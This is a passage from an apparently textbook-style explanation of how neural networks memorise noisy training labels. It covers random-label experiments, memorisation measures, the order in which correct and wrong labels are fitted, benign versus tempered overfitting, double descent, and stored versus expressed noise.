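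Removing regularisation when training on true labels lowered Inception's test accuracy from 89.1% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.8% to 59.8% on ImageNet. Augmentation alone recovered 13 of the 18 points lost on ImageNet. Even without regularisation, ImageNet accuracy was far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation can help, but is neither necessary for good generalisation nor enough to guarantee it.

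These results rule out a natural explanation of why large networks generalise, namely that they are effectively too simple to fit noise. As Sterkenburg and colleagues put the argument, a simple class of models should have a small generalisation gap, so the unavoidable test error on random labels would have to appear as training error too. It didn't. One formal measure of simplicity, Rademacher complexity, is almost a description of the experiment:

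$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\right],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. It measures how well the best function in the class $\mathcal F$ matches random labels. If the class can match any labels, the value is about 1, the largest possible for outputs between −1 and 1, and a bound based on it is as uninformative as the earlier bound on excess risk. The VC dimension, another measure of what a class can fit, has the same problem. Uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result in the worst case, doesn't depend on the labels at all. It therefore can't explain a gap of 14 points for Inception with true labels and 90 points with random ones.

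Only the labels changed between those two runs, so they account for the difference in the gap between training and test error, though a large gap is possible only because the network has high capacity. A network too small to fit random labels would have a smaller gap, but its test error would still be 90%.

Fitting arbitrary labels also takes relatively few weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can reproduce any labels on $n$ different examples of $d$ numbers each. For their 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, each cropped to 2,352 numbers, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in Inception. The construction reduces each image to a single number, different for every image, and sorts the images by it. Each image then gets one hidden unit, whose output is zero up to a threshold just below the image's number and rises after that. A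 unit therefore affects only its own image and those with larger numbers, so one can set the units' weights in order, starting from the smallest number, and give each image its label without changing the outputs for earlier images. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments show that ordinary training finds some.

### Patterns before exceptions

A network that can memorise random labels doesn't necessarily treat real labels in the same way. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, separate the two questions. They define the effective capacity of a training procedure $\mathcal A$ as everything it could learn from some dataset:

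$$\mathrm{EC}(\mathcal A)=\bigcup_{\mathcal D}\mathcal A(\mathcal D).$$

Here $\mathcal A$ includes the network, the optimiser and the number of epochs, $\mathcal A(\mathcal D)$ is the set of functions it can produce from the dataset $\mathcal D$, and the union combines these sets for all possible datasets. The random-label experiments show that the combined set is very large, but not which of its functions training produces when the labels follow a pattern.

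If networks simply memorised, every example should be about equally hard to learn. Arpit and colleagues trained a network 100 times for one epoch each, varying the starting weights and the order of the data, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. When random pixels replaced the images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. The results for real images with random labels fell in between, which suggests that even then the network used some features that several images shared.

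They also trained a small network on 1,000 shrunken images of handwritten digits and measured how strongly the later loss depended on each one. Only a minority of images had a large influence when the data was real, but almost all did when it was random.

The clearest evidence came from networks trained on data in which 20% to 80% of the labels were random. Their accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before they had fitted most of the training set, and then fell. At the same time, their decision boundaries became more complicated. Arpit and colleagues measured this by the share of validation images whose predicted class they could change by altering pixel brightness invisibly, by at most 0.3 on the 0–255 scale. That share rose sharply as the networks went on to fit the random labels.

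Zhang and colleagues mostly used default regularisation strengths and asked whether a network could eventually fit random labels. Arpit and colleagues tried many strengths and found that dropout, in particular, could greatly slow the fitting of random labels while hardly affecting validation accuracy on real ones. So regularisation can delay memorisation past the end of training, though it may not remove the ability to memorise.

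### Why correct labels come first

The order follows from how the examples' gradients add up. With cross-entropy, a training step pushes an example's score for class $k$ in proportion to $y_k-p_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the recorded label and 0 otherwise, and $p_k$ is the probability the network gives that class.

Take 1,000 photographs of dogs in a dataset with ten classes and 20% symmetric noise. About 800 keep the label "dog", and each of the nine other classes gets about 22, or 2.2%. At the start, the network gives every class 10%. Through the features that all dogs share, such as fur and snouts, the photographs then have the following combined effect:

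- The 800 correct labels push the score for "dog" up by 0.9 each and the 200 wrong ones push it down by 0.1 each, so the total is $720-20=+700$.
- For "cat", 22 labels push up by 0.9 and the other 978 push down by 0.1, so the total is about $20-98=-78$.

The 200 wrong labels are split evenly among nine classes, so no wrong class has enough of them to become the network's prediction. After some training, the features shared by the photographs give "dog" a probability of 80% and every other class 2.2%. The pushes on the "dog" score then balance, because the 800 correctly labelled photographs each push it up by 0.2 and the 200 mislabelled ones each push it down by 0.8. At this point the network classifies all 1,000 photographs as dogs, including the mislabelled ones.

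Further progress has to come from features that belong to individual photographs, such as a particular collar or garden fence. Examples hardly affect one another through these features, so their pushes do not cancel. The network already gives a correctly labelled dog 80% on its label, so that example exerts little push. A dog labelled "cat" has 2.2% on its label and 80% on another class. Measured as a vector length across all ten scores, the push is 0.21 for the correct label and 1.26 for the wrong one, six times as much. The wrong fifth of the labels therefore supplies 60% of the total push. As the probabilities on the correct labels approach 100%, their pushes shrink further and the wrong labels make up a growing share of the total, until the network has fitted those too.

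This calculation is simplified, since real networks learn shared and individual features at the same time, but theoretical work supports both parts of it. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that a wrong label reverses an example's contribution to the gradient for its true class. A linear model with enough inputs also has enough directions at right angles to the shared one to memorise every wrong label. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves a two-stage result for a neural network with two classes. At the end of the first stage, the network's predictions match all the correct training labels and none of the wrong ones. By the end of the second, it has fitted the wrong labels as well.

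Pair-flip noise always replaces a class with the same other class, for example "dog" with "frog". All 200 wrong labels are then "frog", and the total effect on the "frog" score at the start of training is $200\times0.9-800\times0.1=+100$. The features that dogs share therefore raise the "frog" score too. With 40% noise, correct labels outnumber the most common wrong label by only 1.5 to 1, compared with 13.5 to 1 for symmetric noise at the same rate.

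If most examples of a class carry the same wrong label, the network learns that label first. In the earlier example, the wardens' volunteers label 60% of wildcats "domestic cat". The network may never go through a phase of getting most wildcats right, and it then has to memorise the correctly labelled 40% as exceptions.

### Counting what a network has memorised

Tracking the two phases requires a measure of memorisation, and Baygorrea and Gomes compare several. The simplest is the memorised fraction. If $\mathcal N$ is the set of mislabelled training examples, $\tilde y_i$ the recorded label of example $i$ and $\hat y_i$ the network's prediction, then

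$$M=\frac{1}{|\mathcal N|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal N}\mathbb 1[\hat y_i=\tilde y_i].$$

$M$ can be above zero without any memorisation. A network that misclassifies some dogs as frogs will sometimes do so for a dog that is labelled "frog". The chance level $M_{\text{chance}}$ is the value of $M$ expected if the predictions had no connection with which examples are mislabelled. It is the average, over the mislabelled examples, of the share of all training images of the example's true class that the network assigns to the example's wrong label. The corrected fraction is $(M-M_{\text{chance}})/(1-M_{\text{chance}})$.

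With symmetric noise on up to 80% of labels, the chance level after one epoch was at most 2.1%, so the correction makes little difference. With 40% pair-flip noise, the chance level was 19.4% and $M$ was 21.0%. The network was giving the wrong class to some images in every class, whether or not they were mislabelled, so this value of $M$ does not mean that it had memorised a fifth of the wrong labels. On average, $M$ passed 10% at epoch 1.8 and the corrected fraction did so at epoch 6.9.

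The third measure uses information theory. Let $Y$ be the true class, $\tilde Y$ the recorded label and $\hat Y$ the prediction. The memorisation information is

$$\mathcal M_I=1-\frac{H(\tilde Y\mid Y,\hat Y)}{H(\tilde Y\mid Y)}.$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about the recorded label once the true class is known. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the prediction is known too, so the measure is the share that the prediction removes. It is 0 if the predictions depend only on the true class, and 1 if, together with the true class, they determine every recorded label. The measure isn't a fraction of examples, and it can be 1 while $M$ is 0. This happens if the network gets the correctly labelled examples right but gives a different wrong answer for each wrong label, such as "ship" for every dog labelled "frog" and "truck" for every dog labelled "ship".

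Training accuracy sets a lower limit on this measure. If the network fails to reproduce a share $e$ of the training labels and there are $K$ possible labels, then for small $e$

$$\mathcal M_I\ \ge\ 1-\frac{h(e)+e\ln(K-1)}{H(\tilde Y\mid Y)},\qquad h(e)=-e\ln e-(1-e)\ln(1-e).$$

With 20% symmetric noise, the networks ended at 99.2% training accuracy, so the information measure had to be at least about 0.93. It was about 0.95. In these experiments, the measure therefore added little to ordinary accuracies except a natural zero. All three measures need the true labels, so they suit experiments better than datasets like the wardens'.

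The main experiment consisted of 89 runs on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 512 units each, and each run lasted 200 epochs. Sixty runs used symmetric noise at six rates from 0% to 100%. Twenty used completely random or shuffled labels, and nine varied the noise and the starting weights separately. The table gives averages over ten runs for the intermediate rates.

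| Wrong labels | Mislabelled images given their true class at epoch 5 | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch when $M$ reaches 10% / 50% / 90% | $M$ at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 / 18.2 / 44.2 | 97.9% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 4.9 | 12.0 / 20.1 / 44.5 | 98.0% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 / 20.9 / 49.8 | 97.4% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 3.1 | 10.3 / 23.2 / 71.8 | 96.2% |

At epoch 5 the networks gave most mislabelled images their true class, although training had paired those images only with wrong labels. Even with 80% noise, a correct label is 2.25 times as common as any particular wrong one, which was enough for the networks to learn the true classes. Memorisation of the wrong labels began several epochs after test accuracy had peaked. By epoch 200, test accuracy had fallen from 97.3% to 85.5% in the runs with 20% noise.

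The runs with no correct labels fit the same explanation. The networks memorised 96% of the labels when every label was wrong, but only 86% of random labels and 88% of shuffled ones. Labels that are always wrong still have a pattern, because no image of a 3 is labelled "3". Experiments on pure memorisation should therefore use labels drawn from all the classes, including the correct one, as Zhang and colleagues did.

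Baygorrea and Gomes had written down ten hypotheses before the main runs. Five held:

- The computed quantities obeyed the theoretical identities, which was only a check of the code.
- The information measure rose on training images but stayed near zero on test images with freshly drawn wrong labels.
- It rose and fell together with $M$, although this was an easy test because both mostly rise.
- Replacing every label with a wrong class gave the below-chance test accuracy mentioned earlier, while random and shuffled labels gave chance accuracy.
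- Stopping at the peak of "statistical complexity" beat stopping at the end or when the training loss levelled off.

The statistical complexity of a prediction is zero when all classes are equally probable or one class has all the probability, and highest in between. The last success was limited because both alternatives were poor. With 60% and 80% label noise, stopping at the peak in complexity gave test accuracy 31 and 60 points below that of the best epoch.

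Four hypotheses failed, all about complexity or related statistics. Two statistics should have peaked during memorisation in at least 80% of runs, but one did so in only 55%. Complexity was much worse than existing scores at finding mislabelled examples. The time of its peak changed when Baygorrea and Gomes rescaled the network's scores, and its path during training (with entropy and distance from uniform probabilities as coordinates) varied more between repeated runs than between some noise rates. The tenth hypothesis, that complexity would stop distinguishing noisy from clean runs after interpolation, could not be tested because no run with wrong labels reached the required 99.9% training accuracy. Later runs with a different optimiser did reach it, and complexity still distinguished noisy from clean runs.

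None of these failures undermines the two-phase order, which also appeared in follow-up runs with symmetric noise on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. But the noise was artificial in every run and never depended on the individual image. If volunteers mislabel badgers only at dusk, a high $\mathcal M_I$ could mean that the network has learned the volunteers' pattern of errors rather than memorised single photographs.

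### When wrong labels come first

Some methods for finding wrong labels, including the one in *ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), rely on networks fitting correct labels first. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order in arithmetic. Their networks learned to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The training set contained half of all possible sums, some with random wrong answers. Each update used the whole training set (full-batch training). In the first epochs, accuracy on the wrong answers rose earlier than accuracy on the correct ones. This happened with several optimisers, both in networks large enough to fit everything and in networks that were too small to do so. The difference was greater when fewer answers were wrong.

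Liu and Lu explain this with gradients. Let $L_c$ and $L_n$ be the total losses on the correctly and wrongly labelled examples, $\mathcal D_c$ and $\mathcal D_n$. After a small step, the average loss in each group falls at a rate proportional to

$$s_c=\frac{\langle\nabla L_c,\nabla L_c+\nabla L_n\rangle}{|\mathcal D_c|},\qquad s_n=\frac{\langle\nabla L_n,\nabla L_c+\nabla L_n\rangle}{|\mathcal D_n|}.$$

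At the start both rates were positive, even though the two gradients partly opposed each other. Liu and Lu attribute the faster progress on wrong answers to the small size of that group, but size alone can't explain it. The opposition between the gradients subtracts the same amount from each group's total progress, so it reduces progress per example more in the smaller group. The wrong answers' own gradient must also be unusually large for their number.

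A simple count may explain this. In modular addition, all the correct sums that begin with 7 have different answers, so if a network uses only the first number, learning one of these sums doesn't help it with the others. Suppose 7 + 50 has the wrong answer 30. If the correct sum 7 + 23 = 30 is also in the training set, training on it makes the network more likely to answer 30 whenever the first number is 7, including for 7 + 50. If a share $\alpha$ of the training answers is wrong, an example with a wrong answer has the same first number and answer as 0.5 other training examples on average. For an example with a correct answer, the average is only $\alpha/2$, or 0.15 at $\alpha=0.3$. The advantage of wrong answers grows as $\alpha$ falls, as in the experiments. The count leaves out anything the network learns from both numbers together, so it can apply only to the earliest epochs.

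Liu and Lu also report the reversed order on MNIST, but the evidence there is weak. After one epoch, accuracy was 2.9% on correct labels and about 10.8% on wrong ones. If the network also recognised 2.9% of the mislabelled digits, the other 97.1% of its predictions would be spread over nine wrong classes. One in nine of those would match the random wrong label by chance, which gives a chance level of 10.8% for $M$. After the second epoch, accuracy on correct labels was 46% to 48%, which gives a chance level of about 6%, and the measured values were 6.5% and 5.7%. These figures therefore give no sign of memorisation. The arithmetic result is harder to dismiss as chance, because with 113 classes chance matches account for less than 1%.

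Full-batch training may also matter, because it pushes the network towards the same wrong answers at every step. The wrong labels in one mini-batch are largely unrelated to those in the next, and Liu and Lu expect mini-batches to weaken or remove the effect.

Another study of wrong answers in reasoning tasks found the usual order, with models learning the correct answers before the wrong ones. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers (the type of network used for most language models) on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct answers to close to 100% of the additions with wrong answers, although those correct answers weren't in the training data. They began to give the wrong answers instead only after step 5,000. The same happened with questions such as "Who is the crush of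 the mentor of Adam?", which require combining two facts.

The difference between the two arithmetic tasks is consistent with the idea that the order in which networks fit labels depends on shared features. Du and colleagues measured accuracy on the first digit of the answer, which depends mostly on the first digits of the two numbers, a simple pattern shared by thousands of correct sums. In addition modulo 113, knowing only one of the numbers gives no information about the answer. The studies also differ in their networks and training, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that networks have no general preference for correct labels and first fit patterns that many examples share. Du and colleagues don't claim that generalisation always comes first, and they mention grokking as a counterexample.

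### What remains after memorisation

A network can fit wrong labels without losing the pattern it learned from the correct ones. In a network for modular addition, the weights of each hidden unit form roughly periodic waves. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each unit. After this change, networks trained with 80% wrong answers had almost perfect test accuracy, so they had learned the rule even though it wasn't apparent from their original outputs. Removing whole units helped much less, which suggests that the network uses the same units for both the rule and the wrong labels.

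Du and colleagues found something similar when they read predictions from the intermediate layers of their four-layer addition model. For additions with a memorised wrong answer, the second-to-last layer gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the wrong one about 10%. In the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The model apparently computed the correct answer and then replaced it. In the questions about people, removing the intermediate person (Adam's mentor) from the model's internal vectors also made it worse at reproducing the memorised wrong answers, although it could in principle have stored them without identifying the mentor.

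In fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing language model, a wrong answer can be a whole chain of reasoning. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites an experiment by Havrilla and Iyer (2024) in which language models tolerated many isolated slips, such as a single miscalculation, but were very sensitive to even a few logical errors that corrupted every later step. This loosely resembles the contrast between symmetric and pair-flip noise, because an isolated slip leaves most of the solution correct, while an error carried through the solution produces many wrong steps that agree with one another. The result doesn't show when a model memorises the errors. The experiments by Du and colleagues don't settle the timing for fine-tuning either, because their models started from random weights, while a pretrained model may already be able to add before it is trained on its first wrong sum.

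## When fitting wrong labels harms predictions: the part played by model size and training time

Fitting a wrong label to one training photograph doesn't necessarily change a network's predictions for other photographs. If a network reproduces the wrong labels in its training set and also does badly on new photographs, the poor predictions may therefore have another cause.

Suppose the wardens put a good classifier inside a program that first checks whether a photograph is in the training set. If it is, the program returns the recorded label. If not, it returns the classifier's answer. This program has zero training error and reproduces every mistake the volunteers made, but on new photographs it is exactly as accurate as the classifier. The harm from fitting a wrong label depends on how much it changes predictions for other photographs, which depends on the learning method, the size of the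 model and the length of training.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by what happens as the training set grows. Let $\mathcal R_n$ be a method's expected error after training on $n$ noisy examples, $R^*$ the Bayes error and $K$ the number of equally common classes. Overfitting is

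- **benign** if $\mathcal R_n$ tends to $R^*$, so that the fitted noise eventually does no harm;
- **tempered** if $\mathcal R_n$ tends to a value between $R^*$ and $1-1/K$;
- **catastrophic** if $\mathcal R_n$ tends to $1-1/K$, the error of random guessing.

For models that predict a number instead of a class, "catastrophic" means that the error grows without limit.

The nearest-neighbour rule is tempered. Take two classes, unambiguous images and a 20% chance that any label is wrong. With enough data, the closest training image almost always shows the right class, but its label is still wrong 20% of the time, so the rule's true error is 20%. If the test labels are equally noisy, the prediction differs from the test label whenever exactly one of the two labels is wrong:

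$$0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.2=0.32.$$

The best possible predictor has an error of 0.20 on these labels, so the excess risk is 0.12. More data brings the nearest neighbour closer but does not make its label more reliable, so the excess does not disappear.

A majority vote among the three nearest neighbours would lower the true error to 10.4%, and a vote among five to 5.8%. If the number of neighbours grows slowly with the size of the training set, the error tends to the Bayes error. But such a vote avoids the harm because it no longer fits every wrong label. A method can also fit all the noise and still be benign, for example by letting every training example vote with a weight that grows without limit as its distance from the image being classified shrinks. At a mislabelled training image, the image's own label decides the prediction, but a short distance away the surrounding examples outvote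 it.

Two methods that both fit every label can have very different errors on new data. Kernel regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of functions, one centred on each training example. Mallinar and colleagues calculate its error when it exactly fits labels with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. With a Laplace kernel, whose functions have a sharp point at the centre, the squared error on new noisy data tends to $(1+1/d)\sigma^2$, where $d$ is the dimension of the data, so in ten dimensions it exceeds the noise variance by a tenth. With a smooth Gaussian kernel, the error grows without limit. The calculation relies on approximations from statistical physics, but simulations agreed with it.

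Deep networks trained until they fit every label appear to be tempered. Mallinar and colleagues trained a large ResNet to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 images. As the training set grew, its error on correctly labelled test images levelled off above zero, at a higher value when more training labels were wrong. Across their classification experiments, each extra percentage point of label noise eventually added about one percentage point of test error, much as with the nearest-neighbour rule. ResNets trained with early stopping came much closer to benign behaviour on a task with two digits.

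In a smaller experiment, a network had to learn that the correct output was always 1 from training targets with random noise of variance 1. Its test error was nearly optimal while its training error was still above the noise variance. After the training error fell below that level, which required fitting the noise, the test error rose and then levelled off.

These results come from datasets of moderate size, and nobody can measure the limit itself. Some papers also use "benign" more loosely. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (Wen, Teng and Zhang, 2022) uses it to mean that validation performance doesn't fall while the model fits more of the training data, a condition researchers can check in a single run.

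### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, combine model size and training time in one measure. The effective model complexity of a training procedure $\mathcal T$ is the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

$$\mathrm{EMC}(\mathcal T)=\max\{n:\ \mathbb E_{S}[\mathrm{Error}_S(\mathcal T(S))]\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Here $S$ is a random training set of $n$ examples, $\mathrm{Error}_S$ is the training error and $\varepsilon$ is a small number, 0.1 in practice. Suppose the wardens' network, trained for 20 epochs, averages at most 10% training error on sets of up to 8,000 photographs, but not on larger ones. Its effective complexity is then 8,000. Training for more epochs or using a wider network would raise that number, and more random label errors would lower it, because random labels are harder to fit.

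The paper hypothesizes that raising the effective complexity lowers test error when that complexity is well below or well above the training set size, $n$, but may raise or lower test error when the two are close. Nakkiran and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to choose $\varepsilon$ or to define "close". The hypothesis is therefore hard to refute near the threshold, where it allows either result.

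### Double descent by model size

In their main experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise, for 4,000 epochs each. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak near the interpolation threshold and then fell again. More label noise made the peak higher and moved it towards larger networks, because fitting a noisier training set takes a larger network. Data augmentation and additional training examples also moved the peak towards larger networks. Rademacher complexity and VC dimension can't predict how noise affects the peak's position, because neither depends on how the real labels are distributed.

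Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation that is backed by theory for linear models but is still an intuition for deep networks. A linear model with as many weights as examples is like a system of $n$ equations with $n$ unknowns, which normally has only one solution. If some labels are wrong, that solution has to bend sharply to fit them, which makes its predictions worse on other inputs. A larger model has many solutions, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels with less effect on other inputs.

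Nakkiran and colleagues got a result consistent with this when they trained five networks, each with its own random label errors, and took a majority vote of their predictions. Voting reduced test error most near the interpolation threshold, so much of the extra error there must depend on which labels happen to be wrong or on other chance differences between runs.

The table shows where they found a peak in test error (test loss for translation).

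| Task and network | Added label noise | Peak as size increases | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, five-layer network | none | yes | no |
| Translation, transformer | none | yes | no |

On CIFAR-10 without added noise, the ResNets' test error only plateaued near the threshold. A five-layer network's test error did peak there when it was trained with Adam and no data augmentation, but not when it was trained with ordinary mini-batch gradient descent.

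Datasets with no added noise can still contain wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that wrong labels are more than ten times as common in the CIFAR-100 test set as in the CIFAR-10 test set, so mistakes in the original data may contribute to the CIFAR-100 peak. But Nakkiran and colleagues argue that noise is not essential. They would expect the same peak if the wrong labels followed a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn, even though the Bayes error would then be zero, because a perfect predictor could use the rule. On this view, the peak comes from a mismatch between the model and the task, and random labels are just one way to create it. A peak alone is therefore not proof of faulty labels.

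In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a small network trained on 4,000 MNIST digits and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The peak grew with label noise. A very small peak remained on MNIST without added noise, which they attribute to errors in the original labels. This explanation seems weak because, at the error rate estimated for the MNIST test set, only about six of the 4,000 labels would be wrong. However, a few ambiguous digits could have the same effect.

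### Double descent by training time and sample size

Longer training raises a network's effective complexity, so the network can cross the threshold as it trains. With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, Nakkiran and colleagues found that test error kept falling in small ResNets, which never came close to fitting the training set. In medium-sized ones, which only just fit the training set, test error fell and then rose. In large ones, it fell, rose and fell again. The final error was sometimes lower than the first minimum, so stopping when test error first rises can be too early.

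Adding training examples generally lowers test error, but it also raises the model size at which test error peaks. For five-layer networks of intermediate size on CIFAR-10, four times as much data brought no improvement after full training. In translation, some transformers had a higher test loss with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000. If the wardens' network is well above the threshold with 10,000 photographs, collecting 30,000 more could bring it close to the peak.

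Early stopping usually removes these effects because it keeps the network from fitting all its labels. Nakkiran and colleagues found no case in which more data hurt a network stopped at its best epoch. In one case, with ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 without added noise, test error still peaked at an intermediate model size despite early stopping. Varying the strength of weight decay instead of the network's size also produced double descent, so a network's position relative to the threshold depends on more than its number of weights.

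### How much noise the second fall requires

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, repeated the training-time experiment with lower noise levels and ten random seeds. For a ResNet18 of standard width on CIFAR-10, a peak in test error began to appear at about 2.5% wrong labels, where it was no larger than the random fluctuations. Below that level, they found no peak at any width. Narrow networks had little or no peak even with 10% wrong labels.

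A second threshold is the noise rate above which stopping early gives lower test error than training to the end. With 2.5% to 5% wrong labels, the standard network had its lowest test error at the end of training. With 10%, the first minimum was lower, so early stopping was better. But Nakkiran and colleagues reported a case with 10% noise in which the end of training was better. The two papers used different optimiser settings and these percentages are specific to each setup, so the wardens couldn't use them as a general rule even if they knew their own noise rate.

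Two papers attribute the second fall to differences in learning speed instead of effective complexity. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, argue that the curve is the sum of several ordinary U-shaped curves, each with its minimum at a different time. Their simplest example is a linear model with two features and far more examples than features. After $t$ training steps, feature $i$ adds approximately

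$$U_i(t)=a_i(1-r_i)^{2t}+b\left(1-(1-r_i)^t\right)^2$$

to the excess risk. The first term is the error from not yet having learned the feature (the bias), and it shrinks over time. The second is the error from fitting noise through that feature (the variance), and it grows. The number $r_i$ sets the speed of both.

In their example, $a_1=a_2=2.25$, $r_1=0.05$ and $r_2\approx0.0011$, so the model learns the second feature about 44 times more slowly. With deliberately strong noise, say $b=2$, the total falls from 4.5 to 3.2 by step 15, rises to 3.8 by about step 75, falls to 3.1 by about step 670 and then climbs to 4. Crossing an interpolation threshold can't cause this pattern, because a model with two weights never fits all its noisy examples. If the model learned both features at the same speed, the two minimums would come at the same step and the lowest total would be about 2.1.

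Heckel and Yilmaz applied this idea to two deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In a five-layer network, the last layer learned faster than the others, and reducing its step size removed the peak and lowered the best test error. Reducing the step size in the later half of a ResNet18's layers also removed the peak. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the peak disappeared when they changed the suspected cause. But smaller steps might also delay the fitting of wrong labels, so the experiments don't completely separate the two explanations.

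Stephenson and Lee propose a related account in which the features a network learns first are noisy and those it learns late are cleaner but still useful. They removed the peak in test error in two ways. The first kept only the 100 strongest components of the training images, which account for 90% of the variation between them, but this removed useful detail and made predictions worse. The second replaced the last layer's weights, at each point in training, with an approximation of the weights it would reach after unlimited training. Test error was then no higher than with ordinary training at noise levels from 0% to 40%.

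In the second result, the network crosses the threshold without a peak, so crossing it isn't enough to produce one. They go too far in calling this a counterexample to the effective-complexity hypothesis, which says only that test error may rise near the threshold. The two-feature model challenges the hypothesis more directly, since its error rises while its effective complexity is far below $n$, but the hypothesis covers only neural networks.

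Fitting the wrong labels is not enough to cause a second fall in test loss. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. By the end of training, all three had fitted both the correct and the wrong labels about equally well, but only the largest had a second fall, which began around epoch 7,000. In its later layers, the average internal signals for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class had moved apart. The medium-sized network separated them to a similar degree without a second fall, so this separation can't be the whole explanation. The networks differed in both depth and width, so it is impossible to tell which mattered. The comparison also uses test loss, which can change without a matching change in error.

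### Storing wrong labels and expressing them

Nikolaou distinguishes the noise a model stores from the noise it expresses. Storage is the information about the training labels that one can recover from the trained model, given the training inputs. If a model interpolates, meaning it fits every training label, one can recover all the labels by running it on those inputs. Every interpolating model therefore stores exactly $nH(Y\mid X)$ bits, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about a label once the input is known. Since they all store the same amount, storage can't explain why one predicts better than another.

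Expression concerns new inputs. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample with fresh label errors, and recording its prediction for one new input $x$. If $q(k\mid x)$ is the share of runs that predict class $k$, the expressed information is the entropy of those predictions:

$$V(x)=-\sum_k q(k\mid x)\log_2 q(k\mid x).$$

It is zero if every run gives the same answer, and with two classes it reaches its maximum of one bit if the runs are evenly divided.

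Nikolaou compared five learning methods on the artificial task mentioned earlier. Each input was a number from 0 to 7 and 16 irrelevant binary digits. The label recorded whether the number was at least 4, but was wrong 20% of the time for even numbers and 10% of the time for odd ones. With 4,096 training examples, fitting all the labels required storing about 2,437 bits of noise. All five methods had a training error of about 0.1% rather than zero, because a few identical inputs had conflicting labels.

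| Method | Expressed information (bits) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Single decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

Memorise-and-smooth works like the wardens' look-up program, which returns the stored label for a training input and, for any other input, takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same number from 0 to 7. A single wrong label hardly affects that vote. Gradient boosting builds a sequence of small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, and its predictions reflect far more of the noise than a random forest's do.

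The link between expression and excess risk is exact for two classes. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the label is 1, and $d(x)$ the probability that a newly trained model predicts the less likely class. Then

$$\text{excess risk}=\mathbb E\big[\,|2\eta(x)-1|\;d(x)\,\big].$$

In the earlier nearest-neighbour example, $|2\eta-1|=0.6$ and $d=0.2$, so the excess is again $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. If most runs predict the more likely class, $V(x)$ determines $d(x)$, and a smaller $V$ means a smaller excess.

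The same measure helps explain double descent by size. Nikolaou fitted models with between 16 and 4,096 random features to 512 examples with 20% label noise. Excess risk rose from 0.034 with 64 features to 0.33 with 528, then fell to 0.099 with 4,096. Expressed information also rose and fell, at 0.26, 0.98 and 0.57 bits for the same three models. Beyond the threshold, models stored just as much information about the label noise but expressed less of it, so the improvement didn't come from forgetting the wrong labels. A small penalty on large weights removed the peaks in both excess risk and expressed information. The largest model still had a higher excess risk than the one with 64 features, so a second fall in risk doesn't necessarily make a very large model the best choice.

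Low expression is useful only if the usual prediction is right. Nikolaou calls an error in the usual prediction modal bias. A program that labels every photograph "deer" has no expression, because it gives the same answer whatever the training data. Like disagreement between two networks, $V$ does not detect mistakes that every model learns from class-dependent noise.

The two papers therefore also define "catastrophic" overfitting differently. Nikolaou uses the term whenever modal bias persists, whereas Mallinar and colleagues use it only when the error is as high as random guessing would give. If a two-class model always gets the same tenth of inputs wrong, its overfitting is catastrophic by Nikolaou's definition but tempered by Mallinar's.

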